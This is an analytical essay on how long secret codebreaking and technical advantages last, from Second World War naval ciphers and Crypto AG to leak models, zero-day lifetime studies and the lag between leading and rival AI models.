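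Enigma decrypts eventually proved that the Germans were reading the convoy cipher. On the night of 18 February 1943, U-boat Command gave up waiting for one convoy and, within half an hour, rearranged three groups of U-boats to catch another, ON 166, which had just received orders to change its route. According to *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy codebreaking unit OP-20-G, the unit's Atlantic analysts warned their superiors on 26 February that the Germans might be reading the cipher, but could not yet prove it.

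In May U-boats suddenly raced southeast and found convoy HX 237, which had changed course to avoid them. Days later the analysts broke a German message that gave the convoy's position at a particular minute on 6 May. The message had been enciphered twice so that only officers could read it. An escort had used Naval Cypher No. 3 to report a position for that same minute, less than two nautical miles away. The analysts could match the two messages only after getting access to convoy files they had not been allowed to see before. The match suggested that the Germans were reading the cypher, and the British had meanwhile reached the same conclusion.

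The joint cipher stayed in use for nearly 16 months after B-Dienst's breakthrough and for 15 weeks after the warning about ON 166. OP-20-G presents the introduction of No. 5 on 10 June as a response to the proof in May that the joint cipher was broken. According to the Admiralty's review, the change was already planned for 1 June and ran late for the joint traffic. If the review is right, the proof can have brought the new cipher forward only slightly, and most of the delay had other causes.

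The British kept using Naval Cypher No. 3 mainly because they were short of codebooks. The Admiralty had made No. 3 available for joint use by giving up an edition meant for its own fleet, which then had to keep using an older book for much longer than planned. The Admiralty had no second edition to spare. Even changing the tables every ten days, as the British did from February 1943, took great effort, because new tables had to reach ships and bases across the Atlantic before anyone could use them.

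The two navies also had trouble agreeing on an alternative. The Americans preferred machines and disliked the British books, but nobody could make enough machines for the British ships. In May 1943 the Admiralty asked the US Navy to let its Atlantic escorts use the standard British ciphers and one-time pads, to reduce the load on the joint tables. The US Navy refused. A joint cipher machine did not come into use in the North Atlantic until November, when about 250 British and Canadian ships had it.

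In December 1943 the British gave their auxiliary vessels a new method of encipherment, and B-Dienst lost traffic that it had been reading easily. Its analysts reacted much as the navy did to its own losses. They at first supposed that the Italian leader Pietro Badoglio, who had made peace with the Allies in September, had betrayed their success, but the Admiralty described the change as routine.

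### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a company based near Zug in Switzerland, later sold weak ciphers directly to the target governments. It grew out of the business of Boris Hagelin, a Swedish inventor whose machines the US Army had used in the Second World War. In the 1950s Hagelin agreed with American codebreakers to keep his best models from certain countries. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in 1970 for $5.75 million. Most of what the public knows about the operation comes from the two services' internal histories, which the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on in February 2020.

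Crypto AG sold secure machines to some friendly governments and rigged ones to most others. NSA designed the inner workings of an electronic model that the company introduced in the 1960s. The model's output looked random but repeated itself often enough for NSA's computers to find the pattern. An ordinary customer could check that the machine encrypted and decrypted messages correctly, but could not easily see that the encrypted text was predictable. More than 120 countries bought the company's equipment, including Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan. In the 1980s, about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that NSA deciphered had been encrypted on these machines.

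Crypto AG's customers had several reasons to suspect its cipher machines. In April 1982, during the Falklands crisis, a former British minister told the House of Commons that Britain had been reading Argentina's telegrams for years. Argentina suspected its Crypto AG equipment, and the company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician secretly working with American and German intelligence, to Buenos Aires. The Argentines kept buying from the company after he told them that the weakness was probably in an old speech scrambler and that their main cipher machine was unbreakable.

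In 1986 President Ronald Reagan cited intercepted Libyan messages as proof that Libya had ordered the bombing of a Berlin discotheque. Iran knew that Libya bought cipher machines from its own supplier, Crypto AG, but did nothing for six years. In March 1992 it arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman visiting Tehran, and held him for nine months. Bühler did not know the machines were rigged, so his interrogators got no useful confession. The company paid about $1 million for his release.

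Bühler began asking questions in public, and former employees described how outsiders had altered the company's designs. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that an NSA cryptographer had attended a meeting about a new Crypto AG machine in 1975. Several governments, including Argentina, Italy and Egypt, suspended or cancelled their contracts in the years after Bühler's arrest, but Iran resumed buying almost at once.

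The Bühler affair frightened the BND, which sold its share of Crypto AG to the CIA in the early 1990s. The CIA kept the company until 2018, when other firms bought its remaining business. By then software and online encryption had taken over much of the market for special cipher machines. Newspapers published the full story in 2020, but changes in technology had eroded the codebreaking advantage well before then, and earlier suspicions had cost the company some customers.

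### Why suspicion was not enough

The German navy's alternative explanations were often true. Allied aircraft did find U-boats by radar, and British boarding parties had captured keys. According to the historian Clay Blair, a secret US Navy study of 1952 found that decrypts had helped to sink only two of the nine tanker U-boats lost in the summer of 1943. A German investigator who attributed most of those losses to aircraft and radar would have been right. Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, describes the signs that the cipher was broken as rather obvious and the investigators' methods as flawed. The criticism of their methods is fair, because they stopped looking whenever they found an explanation that fit. But the signs are clearer to a reader who already knows that the secretary in Washington was telling the truth. In August 1943 the German navy had an unverified, second-hand message with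 no technical details.

The Allies had similar trouble interpreting German movements. In March 1943 U-boats moved suddenly towards convoy HX 229 after it had been diverted, which suggested that B-Dienst had read the diversion order. But the U-boats searched too far north, and the one that found the convoy was on its way to refuel. OP-20-G thought B-Dienst had probably recovered only part of the message.

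The German navy had a particular problem with investigators judging their own system. The service that issued the ciphers also answered for their security, so admitting that Enigma was broken would have meant admitting its own failure. The army gave the harshest verdict. Smith treats this conflict of interest as one of several causes that reinforced one another, along with a wish to believe the ciphers were secure. The British also examined their own ciphers, but they had their codebreakers do some of the work. In December 1943 Bletchley Park's parent organization reported that standard message openings made Typex, the British cipher machine, vulnerable, and the British navy told operators to move the beginning of each message to the middle of the text. A similar rule for Enigma would have made many of Hut 8's cribs harder to use.

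Cost held back both navies, but at different stages. The British believed their cipher was weak but could not replace it quickly. The Germans had a rotor with adjustable notches ready for production in February 1943. It would have made Enigma much stronger, but officials put off the decision to produce it because they still thought the machine secure. The expense of refitting every Enigma no doubt made that belief more attractive. Officials eventually ordered 12,000 of the rotors, which were nearly finished when the war ended.

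Faith in mathematics is best documented for Enigma, where experts could point to the very large number of possible settings. Smith adds that the Germans' early difficulties with British codes made them confident in their own. That explanation does not fit the German navy well, because its codebreaking service, B-Dienst, was reading 30 to 50 per cent of the British Naval Cypher messages it intercepted in spring 1940. It fits the British cipher machine Typex better. German codebreakers captured several of the machines at Dunkirk, without their rotors, and made no headway. After the war they cited the strength of Enigma to excuse this failure.

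The lack of a better product mattered most for Crypto AG's customers. A government that distrusted the company could buy from another foreign supplier, but it could not test the new machine any better than the old one. Many customers also lacked the mathematicians and engineers to design their own ciphers. The Soviet Union and China, which could make their own machines, never bought from the company.

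## Estimating how long a secret advantage lasts

Crypto AG's owners could read their customers' messages for decades, while Hut 8 lost the ability to read U-boat signals after eight months. Nobody can predict how long a single codebreaking advantage will last, but a state can estimate how quickly a group of similar ones will be lost, just as an insurer estimates how many customers will die without knowing which. The calculation is easy, but it needs realistic numbers, which are hard to find.

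### Hazard rates and half-lives

The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that an advantage still alive comes to an end. If h stays constant, then

chance of surviving to time t = exp(−ht)

The half-life is the time at which this chance falls to one half:

half-life = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.693 / h

With a hazard rate, h, of 0.1 per year, an advantage has a half-life of 6.9 years. Its average life is 1/h, or 10 years, which is longer than the half-life because a few advantages last a very long time. Axelrod and Iliev's persistence, P, is the chance that an advantage lasts through one period. If that chance is 90 per cent each year, the half-life is 6.6 years, and if it is 50 per cent, the half-life is one year.

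Most advantages face several threats at once. If the threats are independent, their hazard rates add. Suppose that an advantage would have a half-life of 10 years if the only danger were a routine cipher change, 5 years if it were a spy, and 2 years if it were careless use of the decrypts. Together they give

h = 0.693/10 + 0.693/5 + 0.693/2 = 0.555 per year

and a half-life of 0.693 / 0.555 = 1.25 years. This is shorter than any of the three separate half-lives, and careless use accounts for more than 60 per cent of the danger. If the holder could somehow rule out a routine cipher change, the half-life would rise only to 1.43 years, a gain of about two months. Ending the careless use would raise it to 3.33 years.

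### Why hazard rates change

If the hazard rate is constant, an advantage that has lasted ten years is exactly as likely to survive the next year as a new one. In practice, the danger varies over time. If the target replaces its codebook every January, the danger from the replacement is low in June and high in December. A war, a defection or a captured ship can also change the danger suddenly. *Security Classification of Information*, a guide to American secrecy rules, quotes the view that secrecy about military equipment loses its importance "in relation to events, the timing of which usually cannot be predicted".

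The holder also changes the hazard rate by using the advantage and by telling more people about it. The threats are not always independent, either. In 1948 William Weisband's reports probably hastened a replacement of Soviet ciphers that was already coming, so adding separate hazards for spying and cipher changes would miss how the spying increased the hazard of a cipher change.

A group of secrets can also seem to become safer with age even though no single secret does. Suppose half the secrets have a half-life of one year and the other half ten years. At the start, the average hazard rate is 0.38 per year. After five years, only 3 per cent of the fragile secrets survive, compared with 71 per cent of the robust ones, so the average hazard rate among the survivors is about 0.10. An old secret is more likely to last than a new one because most of the fragile ones have already been lost.

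### Are secrets leaking sooner?

In 2015 Peter Swire, who had served on a panel that reviewed American surveillance after the Snowden disclosures, argued that the half-life of intelligence secrets was falling sharply. In *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, a preview of a longer paper published by Just Security, he argued that secrets which agencies might once have kept for 25 years or more now come out much earlier.

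One cause he gives is that leakers can distribute files more easily. Daniel Ellsberg struggled to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the New York Times had a story about warrantless wiretaps before the 2004 election but held it until December 2005. WikiLeaks has since shown that a leaker can post files online without a newspaper's help. Outsiders can also piece secrets together from scraps of public data, as amateur astronomers do when they track spy satellites.

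Swire also thought the people who keep the secrets had changed. Intelligence agencies rely more on contractors, who move between employers and may feel little loyalty to any of them. Some have listed the names of classified programmes on LinkedIn. The agencies also need technical staff from a culture that often distrusts secrecy. Nobody Swire spoke to in the intelligence agencies called Snowden a whistleblower, but a leader at a large Silicon Valley company guessed that more than 90 per cent of its employees would.

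The private firms that carry messages have changed too. During the Cold War, American agencies dealt with a few telephone monopolies such as AT&T, which employed people with security clearances. Instagram had 30 million users and 13 employees when Facebook bought it in 2012. Agencies also now break into computers more often instead of listening from a distance, and a target's security software may detect the intrusion.

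These causes are plausible, but Swire gives no measured rate. His leading example is the 2015 theft of personnel records covering 22 million American government employees and relatives, one of a series of large breaches. Estimating a half-life from these breaches would also require knowing how many secrets stayed safe. His 25-year figure is the age at which American agencies must normally declassify documents, so it shows how long officials hoped to keep secrets, not how long they actually kept them.

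Cold War secrets may also have stayed hidden from the public longer than from the enemy. As Swire notes, Soviet spies passed secrets to Moscow, not to the newspapers. Weisband told the KGB about the American codebreakers' successes within a year of resuming contact, but the public did not hear of it for decades. A codebreaking advantage depends on what the target knows, so its half-life could already have been short during the Cold War.

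The Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board (1970) how long classified information would stay unknown to potential enemies. The board guessed that tightly controlled information would remain secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against relying on secrecy for more than one year where the information was vital. If the hazard rate is constant, an average of five years means a half-life of 3.5 years and an 82 per cent chance of lasting the first year.

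The board was thinking mainly of scientific and technical information, which a rival can discover independently. Its figure, like Swire's, was a guess. Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research in the Second World War, disagreed with the board, citing a method of detecting submarines that the United States had kept secret for years. Swire makes a good case that the press now learns of secrets sooner, but nobody has shown that the targets of codebreaking also learn of them sooner.

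### Leaks and the number of people who know

A more exact approach starts from the number of people who could give a secret away. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of this kind to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings. Let N be the number of people who know a secret and p the chance that any one of them exposes it in a year, by accident or on purpose. The hazard rate is then

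φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance that the secret is out by time t is

L(t) = 1 − exp(−φt)

When Np is small, φ is almost equal to Np, so doubling the number of people roughly doubles the hazard.

To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed. One was PRISM. He counted all 30,000 of NSA's staff as people who knew about it, took six years as the time to exposure, and assumed that by then the secret had had an even chance of coming out. This sets φ at 0.693 / 6 = 0.116 per year, and

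p = 1 − (1 − 0.116)^(1/30,000) ≈ 4.09 × 10⁻⁶

or about four chances in a million per person per year. The six-year half-life is therefore an assumption that Grimes put into the calculation, not a result that came out of it.

The other cases were the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, and misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory. Tuskegee gave almost the same p as PRISM, 4.20 × 10⁻⁶, based on 6,700 people over 25 years. The FBI case gave 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, about 60 times as high, based on 500 people over six years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which value is used.

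| People who know | Half-life with PRISM's p | Half-life with the FBI's p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,700 years | 29 years |
| 1,000 | 170 years | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 years | 9 months |

Grimes deliberately chose high figures for N. A higher N makes each person seem less likely to leak, and he wanted to show that huge conspiracies would fail even then. That is reasonable for his purpose, but an intelligence agency that used his p would overestimate the safety of its secrets. Few of NSA's staff can have known about PRISM, and if 1,000 did, p would be 30 times as high.

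All three secrets came out, which pushes the estimate of p upwards. Secrets that nobody has exposed would lower it, but Grimes could not include them. He accepts this possible bias but thinks his cautious choices outweigh it. Nobody can check which error is larger without knowing how many people actually knew each secret and how many similar secrets have survived.

The model also had a mathematical mistake. If the people who know a secret gradually die, each year brings less danger than the last, but the chance that the secret has already come out can't go down. In Grimes's original curves it did. In one example it rose to 38 per cent after 29 years and then fell. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced φt with the sum of the hazard over time:

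L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

The results for a constant number of people, including the NSA estimate, did not change.

A smaller problem is that Grimes uses φ as a rate, although his formula gives the chance of at least one leak in a year, which can never exceed one. So even if everyone on Earth knew a secret, the model would give it a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year. This makes almost no difference for small groups, but it does for large ones. For the moon landings, with 411,000 NASA employees and contractors, Grimes calculates that the chance of exposure would pass 95 per cent after 3.7 years, whereas using Np as the rate gives 1.8 years.

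*Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an appendix to the American secrecy guide, presents an older model that focuses on leaks to a foreign government. This model also makes the chance of a deliberate leak proportional to the number of people who know the secret. The appendix suggests about one spy for every 100,000 people with a security clearance, and says this figure is perhaps accurate to within a factor of ten. The estimate has no time unit, so it can't be compared directly with Grimes's p.

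The appendix treats careless people as perhaps 10 or 100 times more common than disloyal ones. The guide adds that the danger from overheard conversations may rise with the square of the number of people, because each can talk to all the others. Ten people form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling a project's staff roughly quadruples the number of possible conversations. If that is right, Grimes's model underestimates how quickly the danger grows in a large organization.

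Neither model covers a target that changes its cipher without hearing of any leak. Access can also survive a leak, as it did with PRISM after 2013.

### How long software flaws stay secret

The best measurements come from software, where zero-days, unlike codebreaking advantages, are numerous enough to count. A zero-day resembles a weakness in a cipher because its holder can use it until the software's maintainers fix it, which they may do without knowing that anyone was exploiting it.

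A private group that looked for such flaws and wrote programs to exploit them gave the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, its records of 207 of these programs, or exploits, from 2002 to 2016. The records let Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, study flaws that were still secret as well as flaws that others had found. They estimated lifetimes from 127 exploits with a known starting date, and counted a flaw's lifetime as over when somebody else discovered the flaw and made it public.

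Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so their full lifetimes were unknown. Leaving them out would have made lifetimes look too short. Ablon and Bogart used the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Suppose a group holds ten flaws and others find one in the first year. The estimated chance of a flaw staying secret for that year is 9/10. Three of the remaining nine flaws are newer and have been followed for only one year, so they count towards the first year's estimate but not the second's. If others find one of the other six in the second year, the estimated chance of staying secret for both years is 9/10 × 5/6, or 75 per cent.

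By this method, half of the flaws were dead after 5.07 years. To calculate an average life, Ablon and Bogart had to extend the curve beyond their data. They assumed a constant hazard rate because it fitted well. This gave an average of 6.9 years (95 per cent confidence interval 5.39 to 8.84), or a hazard rate of 0.145 per year.

| Share of flaws dead | Measured | Constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
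| 25% | 1.51 years | 1.98 years |
| 50% | 5.07 years | 4.78 years |
| 75% | 9.53 years | 9.57 years |

A constant rate fits the data well except at the beginning, when flaws died faster than it predicts. A mixture of fragile and robust flaws would produce this pattern. Ablon and Bogart looked for features that distinguish the two, such as the type of flaw or the operating system, and found none that made a statistically significant difference. With only 127 exploits, they could easily have missed a real difference.

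The 6.9-year estimate excludes flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, although this is one of the most relevant ways for an advantage to end. Programmers had removed the flaws behind 21 of the 207 exploits from current software in this way, apparently without noticing a security problem. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits ended through such changes. The U-boats' change of cipher in 1942 shut out Bletchley Park in much the same way. The estimate therefore measures how long a flaw escapes discovery, and a holder can probably use it against up-to-date software for less time than that. But the estimate also excludes 13 flaws in products whose makers had stopped issuing repairs, and those might last as long as anyone uses the products.

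### How often two people find the same flaw

The studies disagree more about rediscovery, when someone else independently finds the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart calculated what share of the stock of flaws in their records others had found and disclosed within a given period. The median was 0.87 per cent for 90-day periods and 5.76 per cent for one-year periods. Over the whole 14 years, the share was about 40 per cent.

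A yearly loss of 5.76 per cent would imply a half-life of almost 12 years, more than twice the directly measured 5.07 years. The gap probably arises because the stock included flaws that the lifetime estimate left out, and because the yearly figure is a median, which gives little weight to the occasional year with many discoveries. The median loss over 30 days, for example, was zero, although some flaws were certainly lost within a month. The lifetime estimate is therefore a better guide to the hazard rate.

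*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more rediscovery. It examined over 2,600 flaws, nearly all rated serious, in the web browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Overall, 12.7 per cent of the flaws had reports from at least two separate parties. The share was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. These figures come from a revised version, which removed duplicates that Google's automatic testing software had created and repeat reports from the same person.

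Much of the disagreement arises because the studies examined different kinds of flaws. RAND's came from a skilled group that chose flaws it could exploit and searched partly by hand. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to the software's makers. Many people search for those with similar automatic tools, which feed a program random data until it crashes, so they tend to find the same ones. The security company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9 per cent of flaws in its most severe category had more than one finder, compared with 28.1 per cent in the next category down. Subtler or more dangerous flaws may be harder to find.

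The studies also measured different things. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found a flaw that one private group was hiding. Herr and colleagues counted any two finders, including Google itself, and could observe them only between the first report and the repair. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month. Some of those finders may have followed each other's work, which would inflate the rate, but the rate also misses later rediscoveries because people have little reason to report a flaw after its repair.

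Herr and colleagues object that RAND's sample was small and secret, so outsiders cannot check it. The criticism is fair, but RAND's data are still the closer match for estimating how long a secret advantage lasts, because they cover flaws that someone was trying to keep secret. The higher rates are a better warning about weaknesses that many people can find with common tools.

Neither study can count rivals who find a flaw and keep it secret. If a foreign intelligence service had discovered one of the flaws in RAND's sample and used it quietly, Ablon and Bogart would have recorded it as still secret. Their figures are therefore a better measure of closure than of how often rivals gain the same access. Herr and colleagues report that someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws in the stolen NSA hacking tools published by a group called the Shadow Brokers, but five flaws are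 too few to give a useful rate.

RAND's data end in 2016 and the other study's in 2017, before AI systems were finding many software flaws, so neither can show how long a flaw would stay secret now.

### The historical cases compared

Codebreaking advantages have lasted from a few months to almost half a century. The durations below are rough, because the holders often gained access gradually and lost it in stages. Grimes gives five to six years for PRISM.

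| Holder and traffic | Period | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Soviet diplomatic telegrams | After 1923 to 1927 | Under 4 years | Ministers quoted decrypts |
| Britain: U-boat signals in Dolphin | June 1941 to February 1942 | 8 months | New cipher, machine and codebook |
| Germany: Naval Cypher No. 3 | February 1942 to June 1943 | 16 months | Replacement cipher |
| Britain and the United States: Shark | December 1942 to May 1945 | About 2½ years, with gaps | Germany's defeat |
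| United States and Britain: Soviet military and civil ciphers | After mid-1945 to 1948 | Under 3½ years | New ciphers, probably hastened by a spy |
| Soviet Union: US Navy keys | October 1967 to October 1983 | 16 years | The last supplier of keys left the Navy |
| United States and West Germany: Crypto AG | 1970 to 2018 | Up to 48 years | Changing technology and the sale of the business |
| United States: PRISM | To June 2013 | 5 to 6 years in secret | Publication ended the secrecy but not the access |

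The longest advantages could survive a change of cipher. John Walker's ring could supply keys to new ciphers as well as old ones, and Crypto AG's owners could put a weakness into each new model. In the cases that depended on breaking a cipher, access lasted less than four years. Eight cases are too few to prove a rule, but the difference is large and easy to explain, since a target that changes its cipher may remove the flaw by accident.

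An average would be much less informative, because a single case more than doubles it. If the risk of losing an advantage stays constant over time, the best estimate of the average life is the total time observed divided by the number of endings. I left out PRISM because its access continued. The other seven cases total about 76 years, using the upper figures in the table, and include six endings. Shark adds to the total time but does not count as an ending, because Germany lost the war before it closed the gap. The resulting average is almost 13 years, or less than six without Crypto AG.

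The sample is also missing every advantage that is still secret. This causes a larger error for recent secrets, because people have had less time to find out about them. Suppose that all secrets have a half-life of 10 years, and so an average life of 14.4 years. Of the secrets that began 40 years ago, a historian can study only those that have come out, and their average life is 11.8 years. For secrets that began 10 years ago, the average among those that have come out is 4.4 years, since none of them can have lasted longer than 10. The historian might conclude that secrets now leak much sooner, although the half-life has not changed. Swire's examples could give the same false impression even if they are all accurate.

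Other gaps in the record make the estimated lifetimes too long. A codebreaker's success may go unrecorded if it lasted only three weeks, while a spy who sold keys for 17 years becomes the subject of books. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

Only the holders of secret advantages could correct for this, because they know which ones still work. An intelligence agency could list every cipher it has broken, with the date it gained access and the date it lost access, if it has, and then apply the method RAND used for software flaws.

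## How fast rivals could match a secret AI capability

RAND's method for software flaws cannot yet be used to measure how long a lead in AI lasts, because nobody outside the leading AI companies has a list of their secret capabilities and the dates rivals matched them. Most of the available evidence comes from publicly sold products and disputes over copying.

A company or state that secretly held an AI system much stronger than its rivals' might use it to find weaknesses in other countries' computers or to do research faster. A target can end a codebreaking advantage by changing its cipher. A lead in AI can also end because a rival builds an equally good system, even if the rival never knew it was behind.

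The leading AI systems are large models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. In training, thousands of specialized chips adjust these numbers over weeks or months until the model predicts text well. Further training teaches it to solve problems. A rival can copy the finished weights, the methods behind them or the model's answers, or discover the same methods independently.

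### Stolen weights

A rival that copied the weights would have the whole model, including abilities the holder had never shown anyone, without training it. Even a large model's weights can fit on a single hard drive. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi-K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes.

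In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but someone posted them on a public forum about a week after Meta announced the model. The leak shows how hard it is to control a model once many people have copies, although LLaMA did not give Meta a secret lead.

There is no well-documented case of a rival catching up with a leading AI developer by stealing its model weights, but this is only weak evidence that it has never happened. The developer may not notice the theft, because the original file stays in place, as did the key lists that John Walker photographed. A successful thief also has strong reason to keep quiet.

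Stolen weights work for as long as the thief has computers to run them, unlike Walker's keys, which each worked for only one network and one period. But if the holder trains a better model every few months, the stolen one soon falls behind, and a thief who wants to keep up must steal again or use the stolen model to improve its own.

### Ideas carried by staff, spies and hints

Researchers who change jobs take with them their knowledge of what worked and what failed, often without breaking any law. But in 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking trade secrets about AI and passing them to two firms in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

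Intelligence services have good reason to recruit such people. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, former CIA officer Mulligan (2026) lists the performance and security of leading models among the subjects that the agency's officers should learn to recognize. He thinks many people who work on AI are torn about it because they are unsure how it will affect the world. Some might therefore respond better to an appeal about the dangers of AI than to one about national rivalry. He is writing about American officers recruiting foreigners, but a foreign service could try the same approach on Americans.

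A rival sometimes needs only a hint to match a secret capability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, knowing the general design but not the details. The team's program used roughly half as much computing and scored about 80 per cent on an accuracy measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering), appeared in September 2024, and several other companies had reasoning models within months.

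A rival that understood a new method on the day it came out would still have to train a new model, which takes three months in Epoch AI's example, while the leader kept advancing. The rival would also need to run experiments to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese companies, still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying has not removed their need to do research.

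Epoch AI passes on a rumour that Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, reproduced o1's method within about two weeks of its announcement. The benefit seems to have come much later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, reports that OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If the rumour is true and both changes came from reasoning methods, Anthropic had the idea almost at once but needed about a year to get its full value.

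### Distillation

In distillation, a rival puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers, without seeing the stronger model's weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used its reasoning model R1 in this way to train smaller models. The training set had about 800,000 examples averaging 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 4 billion tokens in all. The table gives Epoch AI's reported results on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of advanced science. Model size here means the number of weights in use at any moment.

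| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on the other two tests, so MATH alone would greatly overstate how much of R1's ability it had gained. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold, even across a broad range of tasks, but doubts that the reduction reaches tenfold. A developer that wants a strong reasoning model probably also has to let it learn by trial and error, which copied answers cannot replace.

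In early 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling their models on a large scale. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude. If each exchange used 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, that is 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as in the R1 example. The White House took up the complaint in April. In September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA jointly named those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu).

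The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which American models each company had copied from, and described networks of false accounts and resellers that hid where the questions came from. Some questions were meant to draw out a model's normally hidden reasoning. The agencies said that distillation was "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies developed AI, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations an attack on China's progress in AI.

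The accusers have commercial and political reasons to attribute Chinese success to copying. Their claims are specific enough to make large-scale distillation likely, but they do not show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it. The Chinese companies also have skilled researchers who have published their own methods.

A rival can distill a model only if it can question it, so a holder that keeps its system entirely to itself leaves no answers to copy. If the holder sells the system to millions of customers, distillation is hard to prevent because a copier's questions look much like anyone else's. The agencies suggested that companies secretly give slightly altered answers to suspected copiers, but honest customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers.

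### Independent discovery

Secrecy cannot prevent a rival from having the same idea. In 2026 an American company made a large advance and tried to control access to it, but within weeks another American company had its own version.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. According to Build Fast with AI, the public learned of the model 30 days later, on 26 March, when a badly configured website exposed internal documents, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organizations. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, explains that general release would have given attackers zero-days in nearly all the world's important software.

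OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos was announced. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how well models can attack computers, found that both models had made some of the largest jumps it had recorded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does not call them equally capable. But OpenAI could hardly have copied Mythos in 16 days, since training alone takes longer, so it must have been on a similar path already.

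Herr and colleagues found that people who search for software flaws with the same tools tend to find the same ones. The leading AI developers may likewise find the same capabilities, because they read the same research, hire from the same universities and train similar programs on similar chips. A lead that came from an unusual idea would probably last longer than one that came from taking the next obvious step a little sooner.

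### What the published lags measure

Many of the strongest models are closed, so customers can use them but cannot obtain the weights. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are mostly Chinese. Several groups have measured how far these models trail the closed ones.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This method favours the open model, because it counts the two models as tied if the open one scores higher in at least 5 per cent of resampled results. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

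| Who measured it | Followers | Ability | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models | General | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| yaroslavvb, 2026 | Open-weight models | General | About 2 to 3.5 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Open-weight models | Attacking computers | 4 to 7 months |
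| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models | Attacking computers | 6 to 7 months |

The figure for Chinese models comes from Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries, and the October figure comes from its *Open-weight models*. The shortest lags come from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index and matches each open model with the earliest closed model that had the same score.

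The measured lag depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind by yaroslavvb's measure. On AISI's short hacking exercises, it did about as well as a model five months older. AISI also tests whether models can break into a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that task, V4 Pro did worse than a model seven months older, which had not been the best of its time. Short public tests seem to understate the lag, perhaps because the developers of trailing models train for them. A lead in long, difficult tasks may therefore be larger than the headline figures.

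Score gaps are also difficult to convert into months. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points. Its study of the trend found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points should take almost seven months, which is longer than either of the lags Epoch AI measured directly. A percentage gap is even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7 per cent apart. If both models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores will be close however long one took to catch the other.

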